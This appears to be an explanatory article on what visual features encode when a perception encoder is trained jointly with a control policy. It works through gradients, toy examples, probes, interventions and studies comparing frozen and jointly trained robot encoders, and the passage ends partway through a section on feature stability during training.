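# What Learned Features Encode When a Perception Network Is Trained Jointly with a Control Policy

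## How an encoder and a policy are trained together, and what a feature can mean

An agent that acts from images has to turn a large array of pixels into a few motor commands or button presses. In deep reinforcement learning and robot learning, agents usually do this with a two-part neural network. The encoder turns the observation, typically a camera image or a game screen, into a list of numbers. The policy head turns that list into an action or a probability for each available action. A feature is any number, channel or direction in the encoder's output that varies with something in the observation, such as the position of a ball or the brightness of the background.

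Policy learning for robots long relied on hand-engineered parts, such as an existing vision system that gave a controller the positions of objects. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) asked whether training perception and control jointly gives better performance than training each separately. Their network had about 92,000 weights. At each time step, it took in about 200,000 numbers from a PR2 robot's camera and joint sensors and output seven motor torques.

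Joint training, also called end-to-end training, adjusts the encoder and the policy head together on the same control objective. Nobody assigns the features a meaning beforehand, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature has learned to respond to.

### One loss, two sets of weights

Write o for the observation, z for the encoder's output and a for the action. The whole network is then

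z = f(o),  a = h(z),

where the encoder f has weights φ and the head h has weights ψ. Training also needs a loss L, a number that falls as the actions improve. In imitation learning a demonstrator, either a person or an existing controller, supplies the right action a* for each observation, and L can be the squared distance between a and a*. Gradient descent works out how L would respond to a small change in each weight and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. The chain rule of calculus gives the two gradients:

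head:  ∂L/∂ψ = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂ψ

encoder:  ∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂z · ∂z/∂φ

The error reaches the encoder's weights only through ∂a/∂z, the head's current sensitivity to each feature. A feature with a large weight in the head receives a large correction, and one to which the head is insensitive receives none, however badly it tracks the world. The head's weights are usually random at the start of training, so the encoder's earliest updates depend on which features happen to have large weights.

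An engineer who freezes the encoder trains only the policy head, which must use the features the encoder already produces. An extra loss, such as next-frame prediction error, instead adds a gradient to the encoder that does not pass through the policy head.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning has no demonstrator. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and training makes the actions that turned out well more probable. The policy described above, called the actor, chooses the actions. A second component, the critic, estimates from the observation how much reward is still to come. An action's advantage is positive if more reward follows than the critic estimated, and negative if less follows.

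A basic policy-gradient method multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. The advantage takes the place of the demonstrator's correction, and the gradient still passes back through the head into the encoder. When the actor and critic share an encoder, the gradient of the critic's error also reaches it.

Many image-based agents use a version of this called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to take several optimization passes over one batch of experience without ruining the policy. For each action in the batch, PPO compares the probability under the updated policy with the probability under the policy that collected the data. Once that ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve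 the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82. The same objective without the clip averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

Everything the encoder learns from control comes back through the head, so a rare or noisy reward can leave the encoder with little to learn from. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured this on small tasks that use symbols instead of images. The agent steers a hidden finite-state machine towards an accepting state. In one task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent picks about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and reward arrives only at the end.

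Allchin trained a recurrent network directly to name the state, and it reached an accuracy of 1.00, so the architecture can represent the information. When trained only on reward with a simple actor-critic method (A2C), the even-odd agent reached 0.66 of the best achievable success rate, while random play reaches 0.67. A classifier trained to read the state from the agent's features beat constant guessing by one percentage point. With PPO and the same assignment of reward to actions, the agent reached 0.79 and the classifier beat constant guessing by 13 points, out of a possible 46 or so. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the networks were tiny and results varied widely across the five training runs, but the encoder still learned much less from reward than it could represent.

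### A feature can be present and idle

Take a simple game in which a paddle has to follow a ball. The encoder puts out two numbers: z₁ tracks the ball's horizontal position and z₂ tracks the number on the score display. After some training the head computes

a = 2·z₁ + 0·z₂.

When the ball is at 3 and the score is 7, the action is 6. Moving the ball to 4 changes the action to 8, but keeping the ball at 3 and changing the score to 50 leaves the action at 6. Both quantities are decodable, meaning that a separate model could recover either from z without error. The policy uses only the ball's position, in the sense that changing it changes the action.

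Suppose the demonstrator's action in the frame with the ball at 3 was 7. The policy's action was 6, so the error is −1, and for the loss ½(a − a*)² the gradient with respect to the features is −1 times the head's weights, or (−2, 0). This gradient corrects the encoder weights that compute the ball's position but not those that serve only the score display, so the control loss neither improves nor removes z₂. Such a feature may be left over from random initialization, from earlier training on another task, or from a phase in which the head gave it nonzero weight.

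The head's weight for z₂ may not stay at zero. Its gradient is the error times the feature's value, here −1 × 7, which pushes the weight away from zero in this frame. Over many frames, these pushes cancel if the errors average zero and are unrelated to the score. If the demonstrator plays more cautiously when ahead, the errors do depend on the score, so the weight grows and the gradient of the control loss starts to reach the score feature too. In real encoders, many features also share the same early filters, so adjusting a filter to improve the ball feature can also change the score feature.

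The same gap appears in large systems. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes language models from which a linguistic property could be recovered reliably even when the models could not use it for their task. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies that take a written instruction along with camera images. They kept a simulated scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object, also visible and within reach. Linear classifiers recovered the newly named object from the policies' internal activations with high accuracy. Yet the robot went for the originally named object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, depending on the policy, and for the new one in only 0.5 to 13.0 per cent.

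The instruction still had some influence. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, the success rate of one of the policies, π0.5, fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent on the original tasks in the same group of scenes. The words affected how well the arm performed but had little effect on which object it picked up. Anyone who describes an input as "used" therefore needs to specify which aspect of the action it is used for.

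### Why single coordinates have no fixed meaning

In the paddle game each coordinate had a tidy label, ball or score. Nothing in the loss required that. Take the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and let the encoder put out z′ = Mz instead of z. The new coordinates are

z′₁ = ball + score,  z′₂ = ball + 2·score.

The inverse matrix M⁻¹ has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). For the head to undo the mixing, its weights must change from (2, 0) to (2, 0)·M⁻¹ = (4, −2). The three earlier situations then give the following results.

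| Ball | Score | z′₁ | z′₂ | Action = 4·z′₁ − 2·z′₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 | 8 |
| 3 | 50 | 53 | 103 | 6 |

The new network produces the same action as the original for every input, so the two have the same loss. But neither coordinate now represents the ball or the score alone. Both coordinates have non-zero weights in the head, although the score still does not affect the action, because its two contributions cancel. Adding 1 to z′₁ alone is equivalent to moving the ball by 2 and lowering the score by 1, a combination with no obvious name. Both quantities can still be decoded exactly, but each now corresponds to a direction in the space rather than a single coordinate: the ball is 2·z′₁ − z′₂ and the score is z′₂ − z′₁.

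The two networks produce the same actions but would learn differently from this point on. For the frame with error −1, the gradient on the mixed features is (−4, 2), so a descent step shifts z′ along (4, −2), which changes both the ball readout and the score readout z′₂ − z′₁. In the original network, the score feature doesn't change. Whether an unused feature changes during training can therefore depend on a choice of coordinates that has no effect on present behaviour.

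*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general form of the argument. In a linear network that computes W₂W₁x, replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹, for any invertible matrix g, leaves every output unchanged. How much of this freedom remains in a real encoder varies by layer. Many layers apply a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each unit separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, calls the coordinate system of such a layer a privileged basis because the computation singles out the axes, and a single unit can sensibly stand for one thing.

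Zhao and colleagues list a correspondingly narrower set of exact symmetries for these layers. Units can swap places, and with ReLU a unit can respond three times as strongly while the next layer gives it a third of the weight. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes both cases. Even with only these symmetries, unit 5 in one training run has no particular relation to unit 5 in another. A privileged basis also does not guarantee one meaning per unit, since networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap (superposition).

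How much the internal features can vary without changing behaviour also depends on how robust the network has to be. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks and found that two networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions, and vice versa. Representations could vary much less in networks that were robust to noise in their weights, and these networks had to adopt representations specific to the task. If training favours that kind of robustness, the features are less arbitrary than the algebra alone would allow.

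### What it responds to, and what it does

People who say that a feature "means the ball" may be describing the encoder, which raises the feature when the ball moves right, or the head, which moves the paddle right when the feature rises. Barez and colleagues' definition requires both kinds of link, so a feature's activation must predict the presence of a concept and causally affect behaviour associated with it. By that definition, the score coordinate z₂ would not count as a feature. The looser usage, which only requires a feature to vary with something in the observation, is more convenient for investigating a feature's effect on the action.

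Either fact can change while the other stays the same. If the game's designers reverse the controls and training continues, z₁ may still encode the ball's position as before while the head's weight changes from 2 to −2. Or the head's weight may stay at 2 while z₁ gradually shifts from encoding where the ball is to encoding where it will land. Raising z₁ by one unit still adds 2 to the action, but different images now produce that increase. Someone who compared two checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different moments of training) by looking at the images that most activate z₁ would miss the reversed sign, and someone who nudged z₁ and watched the paddle would miss the shift in what z₁ encodes.

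Joint training can change a coordinate's response and its effect at the same time. For example, mixing by M gives every coordinate a new response and a new effect but leaves the actions identical.

### The policy also selects the data

A policy trained by reinforcement learning affects its own training data, whereas the training images in ordinary image classification don't depend on what the network does. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes each iteration of PPO as running the current policy to collect a new dataset, then using that dataset for the update. As the policy head improves, the agent goes to different places, and the encoder's features adapt to the images from those places.

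Imitation has a related problem. Levine and colleagues point out that when a policy is trained on fixed examples, a small mistake can take the robot into situations those examples don't cover, where further mistakes compound. To address this, they alternated supervised training with a reinforcement-learning stage that supplied correct actions at states increasingly close to those the policy itself visits.

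A policy's behavior can make it hard to tell what a feature means. Suppose an agent always keeps its paddle under the ball. The ball and paddle then have the same horizontal position in every training image, so a feature that tracks one also tracks the other, and no test on those images can determine which one it encodes. A test can distinguish them only when the positions differ, for example because the ball is faster or the policy is worse. Allchin faced a similar problem in the automaton tasks. High accuracy in reading the state from the agent's own play might mean that the agent tracked the state well internally, or only that it kept the machine in a few easily guessed states. He therefore ran a second test on data from random play.

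### Probes, attributions, saliency maps and interventions

A probe is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to predict a named quantity from a network's features while the network stays fixed. It tests whether that quantity can be decoded from the features. Its accuracy needs a baseline, because a flexible probe can learn to produce the answer on its own. As one remedy, Barez and colleagues describe training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and reporting how much better the original probe does.

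*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) calls a quantity weakly decodable if a linear probe recovers it on data like the training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after a controlled change to the scene. In the paper's example, a probe for the target object's position is trained only on scenes where the target is a red mug, so it may score well just by locating the red mug. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take a low score to show that the information is absent, but the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot recover.

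An attribution assigns each input or feature a share of the responsibility for a particular output, such as an action. A simple method multiplies each feature's value by its weight in the head. For the frame with the ball at 3 and the score at 7, this credits the ball with 6 and the score with 0. In the mixed network, the same method credits z′₁ with 40 and z′₂ with −34. Both pairs add up to the action, 6, but we can't relate the second pair to the ball or the score until we know what z′₁ and z′₂ respond to.

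A saliency map is an attribution drawn over the pixels of an image. In a common form, it marks each pixel by how strongly a small change there would alter the output, which shows which parts of the image the action is sensitive to. This version depends only on how the action varies with the pixels, so the original and the mixed network have identical maps. The map therefore avoids the problem of arbitrary coordinates, but it carries no information about how the encoder represents what it detects. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can give quite different explanations of the same output, and that some barely react when the network's weights change.

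An intervention deliberately changes an input or an internal feature to see how the action changes, which tests whether the policy uses that information. Swapping the object named in a robot's instruction is an intervention on the input. Activation patching intervenes inside the network by copying part of the activation from one input into the processing of another. Amnesic probing finds the direction along which a probe reads a property, removes that component from the activation, and then checks whether behaviour suffers. Allchin shifted the activation along the direction that encodes the automaton's state and compared the effect with that of an equally large shift in a random direction, because any big enough disturbance will change some actions.

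Interventions give the strongest evidence of the four, but they can still mislead. Suppose amnesic probing is applied to the score in the mixed network, where z′ = (10, 17). The probe reads the score along the direction (−1, 1), and removing that component leaves (13.5, 13.5). This sets the score readout to zero, as intended, but it also changes the ball readout from 3 to 13.5, which raises the action from 6 to 27. An experimenter who looked only at the score readout and the action would wrongly conclude that the policy relies on the score. Subtracting the score along the direction in which it enters the features, (1, 2), gives (3, 3) and leaves the action at 6.

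The opposite error is to conclude that a network did not use some information because its behaviour survived the removal of that information. Barez and colleagues note that a redundant copy elsewhere in the network may have kept the behaviour going.

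## Robot arms: visual features before and after joint training

By 2015, few neural networks had controlled a real robot arm directly from camera images. Levine and colleagues built one in which each visual feature is a point in the image, so a person can check it by eye. They first trained the visual layers only to locate an object, then trained them together with the motor layers to perform a task with it. Drawing the points from both stages on the same photograph shows what joint training changed.

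### Features as points in the image

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and records how strongly each one responds at every position, producing one response map per filter, or channel. Classification networks usually shrink these maps by pooling, which discards position information that isn't needed to name an object. Controlling a robot arm requires that information, so Levine and colleagues left pooling out. Their last convolutional layer produces 32 response maps of 109 by 109 positions.

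Write a_cij for the response of channel c at position (i, j). The next layer, the spatial softmax, turns each map into weights that add up to 1:

s_cij = exp(a_cij) / Σ exp(a_ci′j′), summed over all positions i′, j′

A fixed calculation then uses these weights to average the image coordinates x and y:

f_cx = Σ s_cij · x_ij,  f_cy = Σ s_cij · y_ij

The pair (f_cx, f_cy) is the channel's feature point. The 32 channels give 64 numbers, and the policy head receives nothing else from the camera.

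For example, a map might have three columns and three rows, numbered from the top left, with a response of 5 in the top right corner, at (3, 1), and 0 elsewhere. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, the corner gets a weight of 148/156, or 0.95, and the feature point lands at (2.94, 1.06). If a distracting object produces a response of 3 in the bottom left corner, that corner gets a weight of only 0.11, and the point moves to (2.73, 1.27). If the distractor also produced a 5, the point would land at (2, 2), halfway between the two objects. The layer therefore works well only when each feature appears exactly once in the image, an assumption that Levine and colleagues call a drastic simplification.

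When locating the shape-sorting cube, the network with feature points had an average error of 1.30 cm. Replacing the averaging step with an ordinary learned layer raised the error to 2.59 cm, and replacing the softmax as well raised it to 4.75 cm.

The design also leaves much less freedom to mix coordinates than the paddle game did, because each output must be the average position of one channel's responses. It does not determine what the channel responds to. A point drawn on a bottle shows where the encoder responds, but not whether the motor layers use that coordinate.

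### From locating an object to handling it

Training began with the visual layers alone. The robot held the target object in its left gripper and moved it through random positions while the camera recorded about 1,000 images. The robot could calculate the object's true position from the position of its gripper, so nobody had to label the images. The visual layers learned to predict three points in space that define the target from these images. A cloth covered the left arm because the network might otherwise have learned to infer the object's position from the arm.

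Guided policy search provided the teacher for the second stage. For each of several target positions, this method fits a controller whose torques are a linear function of the true state of the robot and the object, with separate coefficients for each time step. The network then learns to reproduce those torques from camera images, without receiving the object's position as input. Its loss is a weighted squared distance between its torques and the controller's, much like the imitation loss described earlier.

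Levine and colleagues trained the motor layers alone before training the whole network. They found that this order kept the large errors from untrained motor layers from wiping out useful features in the convolutional layers. Each task took 156 to 288 five-second trials, in addition to the images for the first stage.

The comparison policies use fixed pose features. They have the same architecture and first training stage as the jointly trained policies, but their visual layers do not change after learning to locate the target. The table gives success rates in per cent for three conditions: the training positions, new positions (with new grasps for the hammer), and the training positions with visual distractors.

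| Task | Jointly trained: training / new / distractors | Fixed pose features: training / new / distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger onto rack | 100 / 100 / 100 | 88.9 / 87.5 / 83.3 |
| Block into shape-sorting cube | 96.3 / 91.7 / 87.5 | 70.4 / 83.3 / 40.0 |
| Toy hammer under nail | 91.1 / 86.7 / 78.3 | 62.2 / 75.0 / 53.3 |
| Cap onto bottle | 88.9 / 83.3 / 62.5 | 55.6 / 58.3 / 27.5 |

Joint training gave a higher success rate in all twelve comparisons. Some of the differences are small, however, and each success rate comes from only 12 to 60 trials. For the cube in new positions, the policy succeeded in 33 of 36 trials with joint training and 30 of 36 without it. With distractors in view, the jointly trained policy succeeded about twice as often on the cube and the bottle. A third kind of policy received the target's predicted position instead of the feature points. It succeeded in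 56 to 67 per cent of trials with the coat hanger, which tolerates some inaccuracy, but never with the cube.

Consistent with these results, more of the feature points lay on the target object and the robot's arm after joint training, and fewer on the background. On the bottle, the network trained only to locate it had put points along the right edge, while the jointly trained one had points on both sides and one on the cap. The evidence is example images, without a count of the points, but the change makes sense given the two losses. Locating the target does not require information about the robot's right hand, but hanging a coat hanger does, because the robot held the hanger in one of two grasps and the policy had to infer which one from the image.

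Levine and colleagues conclude that the policy learned goal-driven features that differ from those used for localization. Their comparison supports this conclusion but does not show how the features improved. The pose-trained network was off by about a centimetre, and many of the tasks tolerate only a few millimetres, so joint training may have just made the network measure what mattered for the tasks more precisely.

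### Frozen general-purpose encoders

The fixed features in that experiment came from 1,000 images of one object. Researchers have since trained encoders on large collections of photographs and video, with the idea that one frozen encoder could serve many robots and tasks. *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this approach assumes the encoder only describes the scene and everything specific to the task happens in the head.

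The study tested four frozen encoders. One was trained on ImageNet classification, R3M and VIP on first-person video, and MVP on filling in hidden parts of images. Each was paired with four different policy heads on four simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations per task. They were compared with a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network trained jointly with the head from random weights. The table gives success rates averaged over the four heads. For PushT, in which the robot pushes a block onto a target, the score is the share of the target area covered.

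| Task | ImageNet | R3M | MVP | VIP | Jointly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Can | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Stack | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Square | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gap of 42 per cent "across all settings", but these figures do not give that number. The frozen encoders average 0.47 and the jointly trained one 0.855, a gap of 39 percentage points, or 45 per cent of the jointly trained score. Leaving out the easiest task, Can, gives 42 points, but the paper does not mention doing this. Without VIP, the gap shrinks to 28 points.

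Besides freezing, the two sides differ in pooling. The jointly trained network uses a spatial softmax instead of the usual average pooling, while the frozen encoders ran in their original form. The two frozen ResNet-18s therefore probably used pooling that discards position, and Levine and colleagues' comparison suggests how much this can reduce accuracy. The amount of data also matters. Earlier reports in favour of frozen encoders mostly used 5 to 100 demonstrations, a range Wang and colleagues did not test.

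### Swapping encoders between tasks

Wang and colleagues devised an encoder swap, called Visual Alignment Testing, to find out why joint training performs better. It requires two tasks with images that look the same but actions that differ. In one pair, a simulated arm faces a table with mugs and boxes of spam, and must reach for a mug in task 0 and for the spam in task 1.

One policy is trained end to end on each task, which gives encoders f₀ and f₁. Encoder f₀ is then frozen, and a new head is trained on it for task 1. This hybrid policy is compared with the policy trained end to end on task 1. The argument is a proof by contradiction. If encoders play no active part in decisions, then f₀ and f₁ should produce similar features because they were trained on the same kind of images, and the hybrid should do about as well as the end-to-end policy.

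The other three pairs follow the same pattern. The encoder for Nut Assembly, which involves two nuts, comes from a task with one. The encoder for Pick Place, which involves several objects, comes from a task of moving a can. On a real Franka arm, the encoder for picking up a ball and putting it in a bucket comes from a task of reaching for the ball. Wang and colleagues used two heads. One was plain behaviour cloning, in which a small network outputs the action directly, and the other was a convolutional diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise.

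| Task 1 | Head | Frozen encoder from task 0 | Trained end to end | Reported t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut Assembly | Behaviour cloning | 0.05 | 0.35 | 7.61 |
| Nut Assembly | Diffusion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 10.51 |
| Pick Place | Behaviour cloning | 0.01 | 0.12 | 3.17 |
| Pick Place | Diffusion | 0.10 | 0.36 | 7.20 |
| Real pick-and-place | Behaviour cloning | 0.00 | 0.70 | 8.17 |
| Real pick-and-place | Diffusion | 0.00 | 1.00 | ∞ |

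For the mug and the spam, they compared errors on held-out demonstrations instead of success rates, and there too the encoders were not interchangeable.

The last column comes from a t-test. For trial i, let X_i be the hybrid's result and Y_i the end-to-end policy's, and let D_i = |Y_i − X_i|. The null hypothesis is that the mean of D is at most δ, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.05 to allow for randomness in training. The statistic is

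t = (mean of D − δ) / (σ_D / √N),

where σ_D is the standard deviation of D and N the number of trials. They reject the null hypothesis when t exceeds 1.66 in simulation or 1.73 on the real robot, and it does so in every row.

The absolute value is a mistake, or at least a poor choice. Suppose two policies each succeed in half of 150 trials, but their outcomes differ in about 75 of them. The mean of D is then 0.5 and t is about 11, so the test would show a significant difference between them, as it could for two runs of identical training. This affects the published numbers. For Nut Assembly with the diffusion head, a t of 10.51 corresponds to different outcomes in 72 of 150 trials, or 0.48, although the success rates differ by only 0.19.

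The conclusion survives a fairer calculation. With the signed difference Y_i − X_i in place of D_i, the four simulated rows come out at roughly 6.0, 2.6, 2.0 and 5.0, all still above 1.66. That is less comfortable than it looks, because the 150 trials come from three checkpoints in 50 starting conditions each and so are not independent. The real-robot results hardly need a test, with no successes in 20 attempts against 14 and 20. (The reported t of 8.17 would fit 16 successes; 14 gives about 6.2.)

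The hybrid's encoder came from a different source than the end-to-end policy's, and it was frozen while the head was trained. The table has no comparison that separates the effects of these two differences. Freezing an encoder from task 1 and training a new head on it for task 1 would show how much freezing alone reduces performance.

### Taking part in the decision, or leaving things out

Even if the encoder's origin accounts for the whole drop, the swap does not establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion. That conclusion depends on the assumption that two encoders that only describe the scene will describe it in the same way if they are trained on the same images. There is no reason to expect this under joint training, because an encoder trained on reaching for mugs gets no correction for losing track of the spam, just as the encoder in the paddle game got none for losing track of the score.

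If f₀ output only the mug's position and f₁ only the spam box's position, the head would have to compute how to move the arm. The swap would still fail completely, because no head can guide the arm to a box whose position it never receives. All four of Wang and colleagues' pairs have this weakness, since task 1 always involves an object that could be ignored in task 0. For example, the frozen encoder came from a ball-reaching task that didn't require any information about the bucket.

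The saliency maps also leave open whether the jointly trained encoder describes the scene or works out part of the action (a later section covers how such maps can mislead). They show f₁ responding mainly to the spam box and f₀ to the mugs in the same image. In the real pick-and-place task, f₁ responds to the bucket only after the robot has picked up the ball, while f₀ spreads its response over the whole scene. The frozen ImageNet encoder responds to large objects in general. The spam box and mug pattern would arise just as well from an encoder that measures one object and drops the rest as from one that works out part of the action. The bucket result suggests the latter more strongly, because the response changes with the stage of the task. But the gripper is visible in the image, so a feature that responds to the bucket only when the gripper holds a ball could still be a description of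 the scene.

The disagreement is partly about words. Wang and colleagues say the encoder contributes by focusing on task-relevant areas, and in a policy that performs only one task, picking out the spam box does determine which object the arm will approach. If that counts as taking part in the decision, the evidence supports them, but it does not support the stronger claim that the encoder's features already partly specify what the arm should do with the box.

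An experiment could separate the two readings by using tasks that need the same information but different actions. Task 0 could be pushing the spam box to the left and task 1 pushing it to the right, with the same starting scenes. Both tasks require the positions of the box and the gripper, so neither encoder should discard them. The experiment would freeze f₀, train a new head on it for task 1, and compare that head with a new one trained on a frozen f₁. If the two do equally well, the failures in the original pairs probably came from missing information. If the head on f₀ still does worse, the encoder's features are tied to the action and not just to the object. The demonstrations for the two tasks would need to be of similar quality and cover the same positions, since differences in the data could also make the encoders differ.

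An easier check on the original pairs, possible in simulation, is to give the spam box's coordinates, which the simulator already has, directly to the head on top of the mug encoder. If success returns to the level of end-to-end training, the box's position was the only information the head needed that the encoder didn't provide.

Levine and colleagues' robot provides a partial answer. Their fixed pose features were trained to locate exactly the object the task required, yet they still did worse than jointly trained ones. Imprecise positions and missing information about the grasp, both matters of perception, can explain that result, but dropping the target cannot.

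### Encoders that receive the task

In all these policies, the task was fixed and the encoder received only images. When one network performs several tasks, its designers can also give the visual layers the current task as input, which makes it easier to see where the selection happens.

Marza, Matignon and colleagues (2024), in *Task-conditioned adaptation of visual features in multi-task policy learning*, kept a large pretrained encoder frozen and inserted adapters, small trainable modules that receive a code for the current task, after each of its layers and at its output. Across twelve simulated tasks, including arm manipulation and walking, a single policy averaged 42.5 without adapters and 54.8 with them. The policy head also received the task code, but removing it from the head alone left the score about the same, at 55.5. The visual features therefore carried the information about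 which task to perform. Two of the tasks, standing and walking, begin with identical images, so without the code in the head, only the adapters could have supplied the information needed to distinguish them in those frames.

This shows that a vision module can do part of the selecting if it gets the task code, but not that an encoder which sees only images does so. Marza and colleagues also trained probes to predict the expert's action from the features of a single frame. The probes' R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than the average action, rose from 0.69 without adapters to 0.92 with all of them. Nearly all of the rise came with the adapter at the output, a small network between the visual features and the policy head. This adapter could equally well be counted as the first part of the head, so how much of a decision the encoder makes depends partly on where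 the encoder is taken to end. With only the inner adapters, R² fell to 0.59 while the policy's score rose to 48.8.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, compared frozen and jointly trained encoders more directly. Their policy follows written instructions and has 48.9 million weights, which is small for this kind of system. Its encoder, DINOv2, was pretrained on unlabelled images. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated arm tasks, the policy succeeded in 97.0 per cent of trials when the encoder was trained jointly and 77.2 per cent when it was frozen. With an encoder of the same design trained jointly from random weights, the policy succeeded in 78.1 per cent, so freezing the pretrained encoder removed the whole advantage of pretraining. In *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), freezing the vision encoder of a larger policy built on a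 vision-language model also reduced success, by 40 per cent.

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of action-relevant detail, since a probe for the action reached an R² of 0.81 on the jointly trained features and only 0.24 on the frozen ones. This explanation seems incomplete given their other results. The randomly initialized encoder reached 0.59, yet its policy did no better than the one using the frozen encoder. With a ResNet-34, pretraining on ImageNet raised R² from 0.54 to 0.73 but lowered success from 82.1 to 74.5 per cent, even though the encoder was free to adapt. A higher R² evidently does not always come with a higher success rate. Each variant used only one random seed, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

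LIBERO's Goal group offers a comparison similar to the encoder swap, but within a single network. Its ten tasks share the same scene and differ only in the instruction. DINOv2 does not receive the instruction, so its features have to retain whatever any of the ten tasks might require. A later layer uses the instruction to select from these features, compressing each camera view from 256 visual tokens to 48. When Chen and colleagues kept the image fixed and swapped the instruction, the resulting visual features changed by 49.7 per cent. In a version that passed on all 256 tokens, they changed by only 5.4 per cent, and the success rate on the Goal tasks was 55.8 per cent, compared with 95.8 per cent with compression.

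The action generator in this policy also receives the instruction directly, so a large change in the visual features does not establish that the change determines which object the arm goes for. Activation patching could test this by computing the visual features under the instruction to open the drawer while giving the action generator the instruction to move the bowl. If the arm goes for the drawer, the selection in the visual features controls the arm's choice.

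### When the surroundings change

LIBERO tests policies in scenes much like those they trained on, which favours joint training. An encoder that keeps only what its training tasks needed, or that relies on how the training scenes looked, has no other features to use when the scenes change. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tested simulated agents, not robot arms, in houses whose surfaces looked different from those of the training house. An agent trained with PPO and its own encoder succeeded 52 per cent of the time at the first level of change and 29 per cent at the second. With frozen DINOv2 features, PPO reached 72 and 65 per cent.

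Freezing the encoder does not by itself bring this benefit. Two other frozen encoders, I-JEPA and MAE, reached at most 47 and 35 per cent at the first level, below the jointly trained encoder. According to the paper, the pretraining data and objective affect which aspects of appearance a policy depends on. Levine and colleagues had found the same limit with their PR2 robot. Their jointly trained policies tolerated distractors separate from the target, but tended to do poorly when the backdrop changed drastically or other objects touched or covered the one the robot was handling.

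## Agents trained from pixels: features that settle early and features that collapse

The robot-arm studies compared encoders only before and after joint training, so they don't show when the features changed. Researchers have tracked training more closely in agents that play Atari games or control simulated bodies in the DeepMind Control Suite, such as a two-legged walker. In some of these agents, the encoder changes mostly in the first fifth of training. In others, the features deteriorate late in a long run, until the agent acts the same way whatever is on the screen.

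### Comparing features at two checkpoints

Comparing two checkpoints one coordinate at a time counts any mixing of the features as a change, even mixing that loses no information. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a measure that avoids this.

Both checkpoints process the same images. For each checkpoint, a singular value decomposition keeps the directions that account for 99 per cent of the variance in the features. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the weighted sum of the first checkpoint's directions and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly, with correlation ρ₁. It goes on to a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller of the two sets, with k directions, runs out. The similarity is the average:

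ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_k) / k

If training replaced the paddle game's features, ball and score, with ball + score and ball + 2·score, ρ̄ would be 1, because the old features are exact weighted sums of the new ones.

A more recent measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which *VLA-Trace* (2026) uses to follow robot policies through successive stages of training. Let X and Y hold the features at the two checkpoints, with one row per image, one column per feature, and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

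CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ignores rotations and overall scale but not other kinds of mixing. If ball and score are uncorrelated and vary equally, the replacement above gives a CKA of 0.72, although no information has been lost.

If both checkpoints keep the same number of directions, a ρ̄ of 1 means that a retrained linear probe could read from the directions kept at one checkpoint anything a linear probe could read from those kept at the other. It doesn't identify that information or reflect features in the discarded 1 per cent of the variance, which might include a small ball on a busy screen. It also doesn't measure how the head uses the features, since it would stay at 1 if only the head adapted to reversed controls in the paddle game.

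Both measures need the two checkpoints to process identical images. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that recorded frames are necessary because two checkpoints of a robot policy act differently and so see different scenes within a few frames. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) found that pairing frames from training levels with different frames from test levels gave a CKA well above chance, but so did pairing two sets of training frames taken at the same points in an episode. In the game fruitbot, shuffling one set of frames cut both scores by a factor of about six, because the scores reflected how far into an episode each frame came.

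### Encoders that settle early

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer of two image classifiers during training with the same layer at the end. They found that layers near the input generally reached their final form first, and proposed freezing layers in that order to save computation. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021) tried this in reinforcement learning in *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings*. Their method, SEER, freezes the encoder early in training, then stores its compact output instead of the images.

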